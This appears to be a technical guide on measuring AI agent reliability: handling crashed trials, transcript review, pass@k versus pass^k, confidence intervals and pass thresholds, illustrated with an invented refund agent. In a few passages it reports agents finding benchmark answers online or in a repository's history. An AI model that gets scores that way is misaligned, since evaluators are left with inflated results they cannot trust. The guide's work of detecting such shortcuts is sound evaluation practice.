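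Live websites change between runs, which broke some of OSWorld's browser tasks, so a saved copy is safer where the task allows it. An agent can also find answers online or in the code's history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that one model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor hid that history and restricted internet access.

### Trials that crash, time out or run twice

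Suppose an agent attempts 200 trials, of which 150 succeed, 30 fail and 20 crash. The pass rate depends on what the team does with the crashes:

| Rule | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashes as failures | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| Drop them | 150 / 180 | 83.3% |
| Repeat them once, with 14 successes | 164 / 200 | 82.0% |

A team that drops crashed trials assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests they wouldn't have, and long, difficult trials have more time to crash. Repeating ordinary failures is worse because it inflates the pass rate. If each attempt succeeds 75% of the time and attempts are independent, a team that repeats every failed trial once and keeps the better result will report a pass rate of about 94% (1 − 0.25²).

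Some evaluation software does not disclose how it scores runs with errors. For *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected the code of 50 popular repositories that train or evaluate AI systems and found that none reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the score by default. AgentBench calculates accuracy only over runs without an error, while the coding assistant aider's benchmark counts a run with an error as an ordinary failure.

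How a report counts missing repairs can change a published comparison. Two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran on SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 problems, and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded. Some uncertainty remains even when a report discloses that it omitted problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI left out 23 problems, so the pass rate on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

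Counting every missing result as a failure isn't always fair. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialized one by 13 points on 41 airline tasks from τ-bench. Liu traced the gap to unscored trials. τ-bench scores a trial only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a last message and quit without triggering that ending. The evaluator had scored 98% of the specialized scaffold's trials but only 51% of the general-purpose one's, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. Scoring every trial raised the general-purpose scaffold from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

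Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass them too. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a notice in October 2026, but they have not changed the published scores. If the leaderboard had printed "51% scored" beside the original figure, readers would have known to distrust that figure.

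The refund team writes its rules before the first scored run:

1. A trial that reaches the step, token or time limit is a failure.
2. If the test system or the model provider breaks down, the team repeats the trial once, from a clean start and with the same settings. A program decides this from the error code.
3. If the repeat also breaks down, the trial is a failure.
4. The team never repeats a trial because the agent did badly.
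5. A trial without a verdict goes back to the evaluator, and the team doesn't publish a pass rate until every trial has one.
6. The team keeps all transcripts, including those of interrupted trials, and reports how many trials it planned, completed, scored, repeated and excluded.

The first two rules don't clearly cover a slow provider, which can push a trial over the time limit without producing an error. The refund team counts this as a failure, since real customers would have to wait too. A team that only wants to compare two models might reasonably pause the timer while the agent waits for the provider.

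### Reading the transcripts

An agent's scores may be unfair if the tasks are faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined trials by 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which stronger agents did worse. LLM judges read the transcripts without seeing the scores and decided whether each trial should have passed. The researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors.

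Removing those tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeds in all five trials from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply a figure of only 1.6% on the removed tasks, which is expected because the search started from tasks that agents failed. Removing such tasks raises any score, so the higher figure is only as reliable as the manual checks, and a write-up should describe the fault in each removed case. A search that starts from failures will also miss cases that let bad work pass.

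*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), guidance from government institutes and other researchers, recommends a wider selection of transcripts. Readers can draw some at random and pick others deliberately, such as trials close to a limit, trials with tool errors, cases with mixed results, and successes with suspiciously few steps. The deliberate picks help find problems, but only the random ones show how common they are. If a fault affects 5% of trials, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance.

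A language model can search far more transcripts than people can read. Kapoor and colleagues used one to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. Such a check shows how many flags are wrong but not how many problems the model missed, so Dubois and colleagues advise reading some unflagged transcripts too. In their example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" missed refusals that were worded differently.

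Transcript review also led Kapoor and colleagues to withdraw a scaffold whose built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark. In eight other trials, agents had found the answers online. A write-up should give the number of such trials and explain how the team scored them.

Every entry in the transcript needs a label showing whether it came from the agent, the simulated user or the evaluator. τ-bench's evaluator works out the correct result by carrying out the expected actions in the agent's environment, and the leaderboard's archive recorded these actions as the agent's. Liu found this error in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of those, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the whole correct sequence of actions.

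Reviewers should know the subject but should not see the verdicts or be told what result the team hopes for. The write-up should name the reviewers' roles and list what the team changed after the review. Correcting only the verdicts that reviewers checked can make a pass rate less accurate. The refund judge wrongly rejected about 5 good explanations and wrongly passed about 17 bad ones. If staff read every rejected explanation but only a fifth of those that passed, they would restore all 5 good ones and catch perhaps 3 of the 17 bad ones. The number of passes would rise from 255 to 257, although only about 243 explanations are good. It is better to repair the evaluator and rescore every trial, or to leave the verdicts unchanged and report the errors.

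### The refund agent's run record

The invented refund agent's record, with shortened identifiers, reads as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | `examplemodel-2026-08-14`, directly from its developer. Final runs on October 5 and 6, 2026. |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort |
| Scaffold and system prompt | Code version `4e7a91c`, which includes the full prompt |
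| Tools and permissions | Look up orders, look up the policy, pay a refund, hand over to staff. The payment tool has the same restrictions as the live one. |
| Limits per trial | 40 steps, 200,000 tokens, 10 minutes |
| Environment | Image `sha256:9b2f…`, with 2 GB of memory guaranteed and a kill limit of 6 GB. The agent sees the same date in every trial, and all records reset before each one. |
| Network access | The model provider only |
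| Simulated customer | A second model, also a fixed version. It has a sheet of facts for each case and answers only what the agent asks. |
| Evaluators | Payment checker, judge and expected outcomes, all version 1 |
| Trials | 60 cases with 5 trials each. The team planned, completed and scored 300 trials, repeated none and excluded none. |
| Running conditions | 10 trials at a time. The logs give the start time, tokens, tool calls and cost of each trial. |
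| Transcript review | One random trial from each case, plus every other failed trial. Two members of the support team read them in mixed order, without the verdicts. |
| Changes after the review | None to the agent, cases, evaluators or verdicts. An appendix lists the verdicts that the readers disputed. |

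## Calculating pass rates and their uncertainty

The refund agent attempted each of its 60 cases five times, with these invented results:

| Successes in five trials | Cases | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 | 245 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 281 |

The average pass rate is 281 out of 300, or 93.7%. An agent that always fails the same four cases and passes the rest could have earned this rate, and so could one that fails any case about one time in 16. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a team can work on a fixed set of failures, or keep such requests away from the agent, but can't do either if different cases fail in each run. The comment therefore recommends that evaluators report how much the results for each task vary between runs.

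### Pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures use the repeated trials: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance of k successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimators for a case with c successes in n trials:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so k can't be larger than n. Suppose a case has four successes in five trials and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The suite's score is the average over its cases. The formulas assume that the trials are interchangeable, which isn't true if one trial changes the starting conditions of the next.

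For the refund agent, the estimators give:

| k | Pass@k | Pass^k | 93.7% to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 86.0% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 81.7% | 72.1% |

Pass@k suits work where somebody can recognize a successful attempt and discard the rest, such as writing a program that comes with good tests. It's the wrong measure for refunds, because the shop can't make five decisions about a customer's money and keep the best one. The agent's pass@5 is 100% even though 19 trials failed.

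*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to apply the same rules reliably across conversations. But most customers ask for a given refund only once, so the average pass rate better predicts how many get the right result. Pass^5 instead estimates how often five customers with the same request would all get the right result.

The choice of measure can greatly change how good an agent appears. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had an average pass rate of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. Anyone who reports one of these figures has to name the measure and the value of k.

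### Why 93.7% to the fifth power is too low

The refund agent passed all five trials in 49 of 60 cases, or 81.7%. This is higher than the 72.1%, or about 43 cases, given by raising the average pass rate of 93.7% to the fifth power. That calculation assumes that every case has the same chance of success, but 13 of the 19 failures were in five cases, which left more cases with no failures.

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. That figure holds for a single task, or for a suite whose tasks are all equally hard. If the agent always passed three quarters of the tasks and never passed the rest, its pass^3 would be 75%. Readers can't work out from the average alone where between 42% and 75% an agent's pass^3 lies. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average of 66.50% and a pass^20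 of 47.53%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%.

Another shortcut is to raise each case's pass rate to the power k and average the results. This gives the refund agent 85.3% instead of 81.7%, because a case with four successes in five counts as 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, although the agent didn't pass all five. Li and colleagues apparently used this method. They report a pass^20 of 17.60% for the model Kimi-K3, but 89 of 507 tasks would be 17.55% and 90 would be 17.75%, so the figure can't be the share of tasks with 20 successes. The shortcut never understates the result, so the true figures are probably lower. A write-up should state which formula it used.

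Five successes in a row don't prove that an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds on a test case 90% of the time will pass all five trials 59% of the time.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly. They ran 15 models five times each on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

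(2 × pass rate on the task − 1)²

A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

Consistency was low for every model, and newer models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The models tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The temperature was zero for the models that allow it, so the agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use. The study used only one scaffold for each set of tasks.

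By this measure, the refund agent scores 0.86. The score should appear beside a pass rate, since an agent that failed every run would score 1. It also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing each time scores 0.2 on average, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. Scores from five runs and from twenty are therefore not comparable. These results are also not comparable with those from the earlier preprint, which contained a mistake in the consistency calculation.

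*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make results look steadier, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, so the average score becomes a less precise estimate of performance on new questions.

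### What 300 trials show about new cases

If the refund agent misreads the policy on gift cards and fails a gift card case five times, the team has learned a lot about that case but has found only one weakness. Without that case in the suite, none of the five failures would have appeared. A customer's unrelated request is like a new case, so repeating the old cases tells the team little about how the agent will handle it.

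If the 300 trials were independent, the standard error of the pass rate would be 1.4 percentage points. The standard error calculated from the spread of the 60 case averages is 2.0 points, about 1.4 times as large. This means the variance is about twice as large, which is also the effect of halving the number of independent trials, so the 300 trials give only about as precise an estimate as 150 independent ones.

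Adding trials per case soon does little to make the pass rate more precise. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from chance in the answers, and repeating trials reduces only the second. As an estimate for new cases, the refund agent's pass rate has a margin of about 4.0 points either way. Running ten trials per case instead of five would reduce the margin to 3.6 points, and unlimited trials would reduce it to 3.1. Doubling the cases to 120, with five trials each, would reduce it to about 2.8 points, provided the new cases varied as much as the old ones. A team that can run another 300 trials should therefore use them on new cases, unless it mainly wants to measure consistency.

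Different cases can also overlap, for example when they are made from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. An interval that ignored the templates was equally wide in both designs, and its chance of containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Shared sources mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where drawing 40 tasks from two software projects instead of at random raised the typical standard deviation by a quarter.

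The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole groups of related cases. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from a single project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because data from one project contain no information about how projects differ. Qiu recommends estimating the variation between projects from earlier results instead. The refund team's cases 12 and 47 are also a related pair. One pair hardly affects the standard error, but if half the suite consisted of pairs, the team should treat each pair as a group.

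### Three intervals for the same pass rate

All of these are 95% intervals around the refund agent's 93.7%:

| Interval | What it allows to vary | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90.3% to 95.9% | The outcomes of 300 trials, as if each were a separate case | Nothing useful here, since the trials aren't independent |
| 91.3% to 96.1% | The outcomes of trials on these 60 cases | How often would the agent succeed if it kept attempting the same cases? |
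| 89.7% to 97.6% | The outcomes and the choice of cases | How often would it succeed on other cases of this kind? |

The interval from 90.3% to 95.9% comes from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed rate p in n independent trials, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula is sound, but the team would be wrong to enter 300 for n.

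For the same 60 cases, the team estimates the variance of each case's average as p(1 − p)/4, where p is that case's pass rate. It divides by 4 rather than 5 because it estimated p from the same five trials. The 60 variances add up to 0.54. Dividing that sum by 60² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 2.4 points either way.

To estimate the uncertainty in the pass rate for other cases of this kind, the team needs only the 60 averages. Their standard deviation is 15.4 points, and dividing it by the square root of 60 gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Because the team estimated the spread from only 60 averages, it multiplies the standard error by 2.00 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of error of 4.0 points.

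*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, calls the two quantities *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The estimate can be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. The refund agent's interval is 91.3% to 96.1% for benchmark accuracy and 89.7% to 97.6% for generalized accuracy.

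Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three sets of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who sees only "model A is significantly better" can't tell which accuracy is meant. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Repeated trials narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy.

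*Generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulty, narrowed the intervals further. They need more assumptions about the data but provide some ways to check them. They can also show where variation comes from. For example, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but on the table problems they were more consistent on each question and their results varied more between questions. These were question-and-answer tests, so the gain in precision may not be the same for agents.

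Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a regression suite, because the team reruns the same cases. The refund team is deciding whether to let the agent answer new customers, so it reports the interval for generalized accuracy. "Cases of this kind" means cases from the same sources in the same proportions, half of them ordinary refunds. The interval does not account for a different mix of cases among real customers, or for mistakes by the judge.

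### The dispute over small suites

Both of the refund team's case-based intervals rely on the *normal approximation*, which treats an average as if it followed a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples. Miller recommends the approximation for evaluations with many questions. For most of these, he considers it unnecessary to use bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

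Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialized suites are too small for the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and known true pass rates. At 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The approximation also fails when an agent passes every case. If the refund agent had passed all 60 cases in a single run, the approximation would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula would give 94.0% to 100%.

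Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all pass rates are equally likely and updates it with the results. They accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its conditions hold, but it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough. The recommended methods are about as easy to compute and no worse on large suites. Some critics object that Bayesian results depend on the starting assumption, but when the researchers tested their intervals on models that were much better or worse than it implied, the intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

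The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests, since Miller's formula also requires a large number of questions. Miller illustrates it with a set of 164, which Bowyer and colleagues would probably consider too few. Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument for the refund agent's suite of 60 cases, because the case averages don't follow a bell curve and 49 of them are exactly 100%.

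The team still has to account for repeated trials if it switches formulas. The misleading interval from 90.3% to 95.9%, for example, is a Wilson interval. In the simulations with related questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups was accurate at every sample size. A simpler compromise is to use Wilson's formula with 150 trials, the number of independent trials that the 300 are equivalent to. This gives 88.6% to 96.6%, about a percentage point lower at each end than the refund team's interval. The difference could matter if the pass threshold is nearby, so the team should choose its method before it sees the results.

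Pass^5 is easier to handle because each case either passed all five trials or didn't. With 49 successes in 60 cases, Wilson's formula gives a range of 70.1% to 89.4%. A report that gives only "81.7%" doesn't show how wide this range is.

### Microsoft's three runs and 5%

Teams that want a rule of thumb instead can use Microsoft's guide to interpreting evaluation scores, which recommends running the full suite at least three times and using the average as a baseline. When language models do the grading, the guide considers up to 5% variance between runs normal and recommends investigating the grader if variance exceeds 10%. For suites of 50 or more cases, it treats a score change of 5% or more as meaningful and, if in doubt, recommends comparing three-run averages from before and after the change.

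The guide doesn't present 5% as a confidence interval, so "three runs, plus or minus 5%" would misstate it. It also doesn't define "variance". If it means the gap between the highest and lowest run, the refund agent would often look unstable even when nothing had changed. One attempt at all 60 cases has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so three runs of the same agent would span 5 points or more about half the time. The guide also requires less than 5% variance before a team stops making improvements, so the refund team might have to keep rerunning its suite until the runs happened to span less than 5 points.

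The advice on changes works better. Two single runs of the unchanged agent would differ by at least 5 points about a quarter of the time, but two averages of three runs would differ that much only about 3% of the time. But the team would miss many real changes. If the agent truly became 5 points worse, the averages would show a drop of at least 5 points only about half the time.

Even this result depends on the refund agent's consistency. Suppose another agent had a 70% chance of success on each of 50 cases. More than a third of the time, two averages, each over three runs, would differ by at least 5 points even if the agent hadn't changed. But on a suite of thousands of cases, a change of 2 points could easily be real. The rule also doesn't cover new cases, because every run uses the same ones.

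To compare two versions of an agent, Miller recommends subtracting their scores case by case and calculating the standard error from the differences. Hard cases tend to be hard for both versions, so the subtraction removes much of the variation. The list of differences is also worth reading in full. If the number of successes on case 47, the late request about the blue jacket, fell from five to none in the new version, the suite's pass rate would fall by only 1.7 points, but the agent would be getting all of those requests wrong.

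## Setting the acceptable pass rate and reaching a verdict

The team has to decide what pass rate the shop needs before it sees the refund agent's result of 93.7%. The *pass threshold* is the pass rate required for a stated decision. The refund team set it at 90% for letting the agent handle live requests without staff checking each one. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether 90% is a careful estimate or an arbitrary round figure, so the write-up also needs to give the reason for the threshold, the date it was set, and a rule for results close to it.

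### What can justify a threshold

The best reason is usually the cost of a failure, together with the chance that somebody catches it in time. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant, and the same reasoning works for choosing between an agent and staff. If the agent is cheaper, it can be somewhat less reliable before the shop loses money:

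required pass rate = staff's pass rate − saving per request / average cost of a failure

Suppose the shop's staff handle 98% of requests correctly and the agent saves $2.80 per request. Half of all failures cost $10 each because somebody catches them early, and the other half cost $60 each, so the average failure costs $35. The required pass rate is 98% − $2.80/$35, or 90%.

The result depends heavily on the chance of catching a failure, which is often a guess. If staff caught only a fifth of the failures, the average cost would rise to $50 and the threshold to 92.4%. If they caught four fifths, the threshold would fall to 84%. A write-up should show this range and mention that the calculation describes everyday requests, while half of the test suite is harder. If the agent does worse on the harder requests, requiring 90% on the suite is stricter than the costs justify.

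A shop can also have staff check some of the agent's work instead of demanding a better agent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that a check is worthwhile if the chance that the work is correct is below

1 − error rate after the check − cost of the check / cost of an error

The threshold for checking an agent's work depends on how much an error would cost. Suppose a check costs $2 and leaves 1% of requests wrong. If an error involving a T-shirt would cost $35, the check saves money on average when the agent is less than 93.3% likely to be right. If an error involving an expensive coat would cost $400, that threshold rises to 98.5%.

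In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore set the target for the agent and its reviewers together. They tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audit cases and referred cases to a person when an agent reported low confidence. On their own, agents built on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. Under stated assumptions about the reviewers, reaching a target of 76% required people to check 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. A 76% threshold for the agents alone would have failed both without showing this difference. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses regulated firms, suggests asking vendors whether a system can identify its own errors, since this determines how much people have to check.

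Staff performance on the same cases is another good basis, because it shows what customers get now. Microsoft's *Common evaluation approaches* recommends measuring the existing system first and points out that people who route support tickets make mistakes too. The refund team could have support staff answer the 60 test requests and score their work the same way. It can't reuse the 98% from the cost calculation, because the test requests are harder. If staff got 91% of them right, a threshold of 95% could reject an agent that was better than the staff. Microsoft also accepts a new system that only matches the old one, provided it saves time or money. The team then has to state how many percentage points below the staff's score still counts as a match.

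When a team replaces one version of an agent with another, it can require the new version to do at least as well. This guards against decline but doesn't show that either version is good enough. The requirement can also be loose. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), the threshold for task success is 80%, a figure from an earlier study that was set 12 to 15 points below the agent's usual 92% to 95%. The agent could fail more than twice as often as usual and still pass. The paper justifies its safety threshold of 95% by "responsible AI deployment norms", although one unsafe answer in 20 would be far too many for most services.

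Sometimes a contract or law governs the acceptable pass rate. If a contract promises that 95% of refunds will be correct, the write-up should quote the clause and say whether the team compares the 95% with the observed rate or with the lower end of the interval around it. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, calls for testing high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose, but it leaves the numbers to the developer. A refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but it is sensible to set the threshold before testing any agent.

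### Published pass rates are conventions

Teams with no basis for choosing their own pass rate often adopt a published one. Microsoft's *Review the agent evaluation checklist* advises teams to aim for "a realistic pass rate of 80-90%", based on business needs. The advice appears in a tip about replies that vary between runs, at a stage when the team is still improving its first test cases. Microsoft cites no study or other evidence that agents released at 80% served their users well. It also calls the core cases the "must pass" set, which is hard to reconcile with letting the agent fail a fifth of them. In Microsoft's example of a finished suite, the pass rates for separate qualities range from 91% to 100%.

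The 85% threshold in Microsoft's *Evaluate your AI agents* has even less support, because the guide gives it only as an example. It also applies only to "task adherence", an LLM judge's verdict on whether the agent followed its instructions, not to overall success. The guide's sample test set contains three queries, so an agent could reach 85% only by passing all of them.

Anthropic gives no data for its figure of nearly 100% for regression suites, but the figure follows from their purpose. "Nearly" still needs to be defined as a specific number. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 50 regression cases will fail at least one of them in about 40% of runs, so requiring exactly 100% would repeatedly block releases when nothing had changed.

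None of these figures is unreasonable as a first guess. But a team that writes "Microsoft recommends 80 to 90%" has explained only where it found its threshold. The shop's manager still needs to know what happens to customers when the agent fails in the other 10 to 20% of cases.

### A separate limit for grave errors

A single pass rate can hide a dangerous weakness. In 75 of its 300 trials, the refund agent must refuse the request or hand it over, so any payment is forbidden. The agent could make a forbidden payment in 30 of those 75 trials (40%) and still have an overall pass rate of 90% if it passed every other trial.

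*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends setting strict caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and improving success rate, speed and cost only within those caps. Chatrath and colleagues also allow a separate limit on the chance of a specified severe event. *EverydayBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to single tasks. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3, so excellent formatting can't make up for a useless answer.

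The cost calculation can account for grave errors, such as forbidden payments, only if the team knows how often they happen and what they cost. For rare errors the team usually doesn't know, and a few trials can't provide a reliable average. Some losses are also hard to price, such as a customer's trust after the shop refunds a stranger for that customer's order.

A team could improve its chances of passing a rule of "no forbidden payments" by running fewer trials. If an agent makes such a payment 1% of the time, it has a 47% chance of making none in 75 independent trials, but only a 5% chance in 299. The rule therefore has to fix the number of trials, and the write-up has to state what rate of forbidden payments a clean result rules out.

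### Pass, fail or inconclusive

If the team compared only the observed pass rate with the threshold, an agent whose true rate was exactly 90% would pass about half the time. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts based on the 95% confidence interval:

- Pass if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold.
- Fail if the whole interval lies below it.
- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

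Suppose the threshold is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of independent trials. Wilson's formula gives these verdicts:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj reports slightly different limits but reaches the same verdicts. Every row has the same observed rate, and only the amount of evidence changes.

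An inconclusive result means that the trials don't show whether the agent meets the required pass rate, and the team has to decide in advance how to respond. Under Bhardwaj's scheme, a failed suite blocks the release and an inconclusive one goes to a person for review. This is practical, but a reviewer who sees the same inconclusive numbers and is under pressure to release may simply approve the release. The plan should name the options, such as a limited release with staff checks or a new test with a stated number of trials.

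Bhardwaj applies the rule to each test scenario separately, with many trials for each, and fails the suite if any scenario fails. The refund team applies the rule to the suite's pass rate instead, because it runs only five trials per case. Even five successes out of five give an interval of 56.6% to 100%, so no case could pass at 90%. Passing one case would take 35 successes in a row, so passing all 60 would take 2,100 trials.

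Separate verdicts also make a false alarm more likely. If 60 independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, at least one will do so about 95% of the time. Bhardwaj uses the *Holm–Bonferroni correction*, which sets a stricter standard of evidence for each test when there are many tests.

### How many trials a verdict needs

The required number of trials depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a team needs at least 299 independent trials with no failures, because the chance of that result at a 1% failure rate is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure for tests of harmful output, and 2,995 trials for a rate of 0.1%. The survey on trustworthy agents reports that many teams tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. Those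 teams would need about 3,000 trials with no catastrophic events to show that they meet this limit.

The usual 5% is a convention, and Kaur shows how to derive the standard of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If harmful output rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely at the start, and releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the results must be 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. This takes 915 trials with no harmful output. A team that considered the release ten times as bad as the delay would need 458.

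Regression tests ask whether a new version has become worse. Suppose the agent used to pass 90% of the time, and the team wants a 90% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it treats the old 90% as a known, fixed baseline, it needs

(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1²

trials of the new version, or 102 after rounding up. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and the 90%. If the team has to measure both versions, chance affects both results, and it needs

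(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1²

or 215 trials of each version.

| What the team wants to show | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| A failure rate below 1%, if no trial fails | 299 |
| A failure rate below 0.1%, if no trial fails | 2,995 |
| A fall from a fixed baseline of 90% to 80% | 102 |
| The same fall, with both versions tested | 215 per version |

These numbers assume independent trials, so a team can't reach 299 by running 15 similar cases 20 times each. Kaur points out that with groups of 25 related prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, a test provides about 29% as much information as one with the same number of independent prompts. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for choosing the number of runs. The team has to do it before testing, while it can still change the budget or the claim.

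### The cost objection and sequential testing

Rigorous testing can be expensive. In Bhardwaj's example, one regression check runs 50 scenarios with 100 trials each. At $5 to $15 per trial, the check costs $25,000 to $75,000, and some teams change their agents several times a day. Cost is the biggest problem for agents that work for hours. Bhardwaj's experiments used short tasks, and their 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. A refund agent that reads a few records is closer in cost to these short tasks.

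For expensive agents, Bhardwaj recommends *sequential testing*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible pass rates, here 90% and 80%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

1. A success lowers the score by 0.118, because it is slightly more likely at 90% than at 80%.
2. A failure raises it by 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at 80%.
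3. If the score falls to −2.25, the agent passes. If it rises to 2.89, the agent fails. Otherwise the team runs another trial.

With these two limits, the test has about a 5% chance of wrongly failing an agent whose true pass rate is 90% and about a 10% chance of wrongly passing one whose true pass rate is 80%. An agent that never fails passes after 20 trials, and each failure means it needs about six more successes to pass. By the paper's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average at either true pass rate, roughly half the 102 that a fixed-length test needs. The paper's worked example gives 52 and 34 trials, which don't follow from those formulas.

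Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction of 78%, from 100 trials to 22. But every agent in that experiment passed every trial, which is the easiest possible case, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects a falling pass rate.

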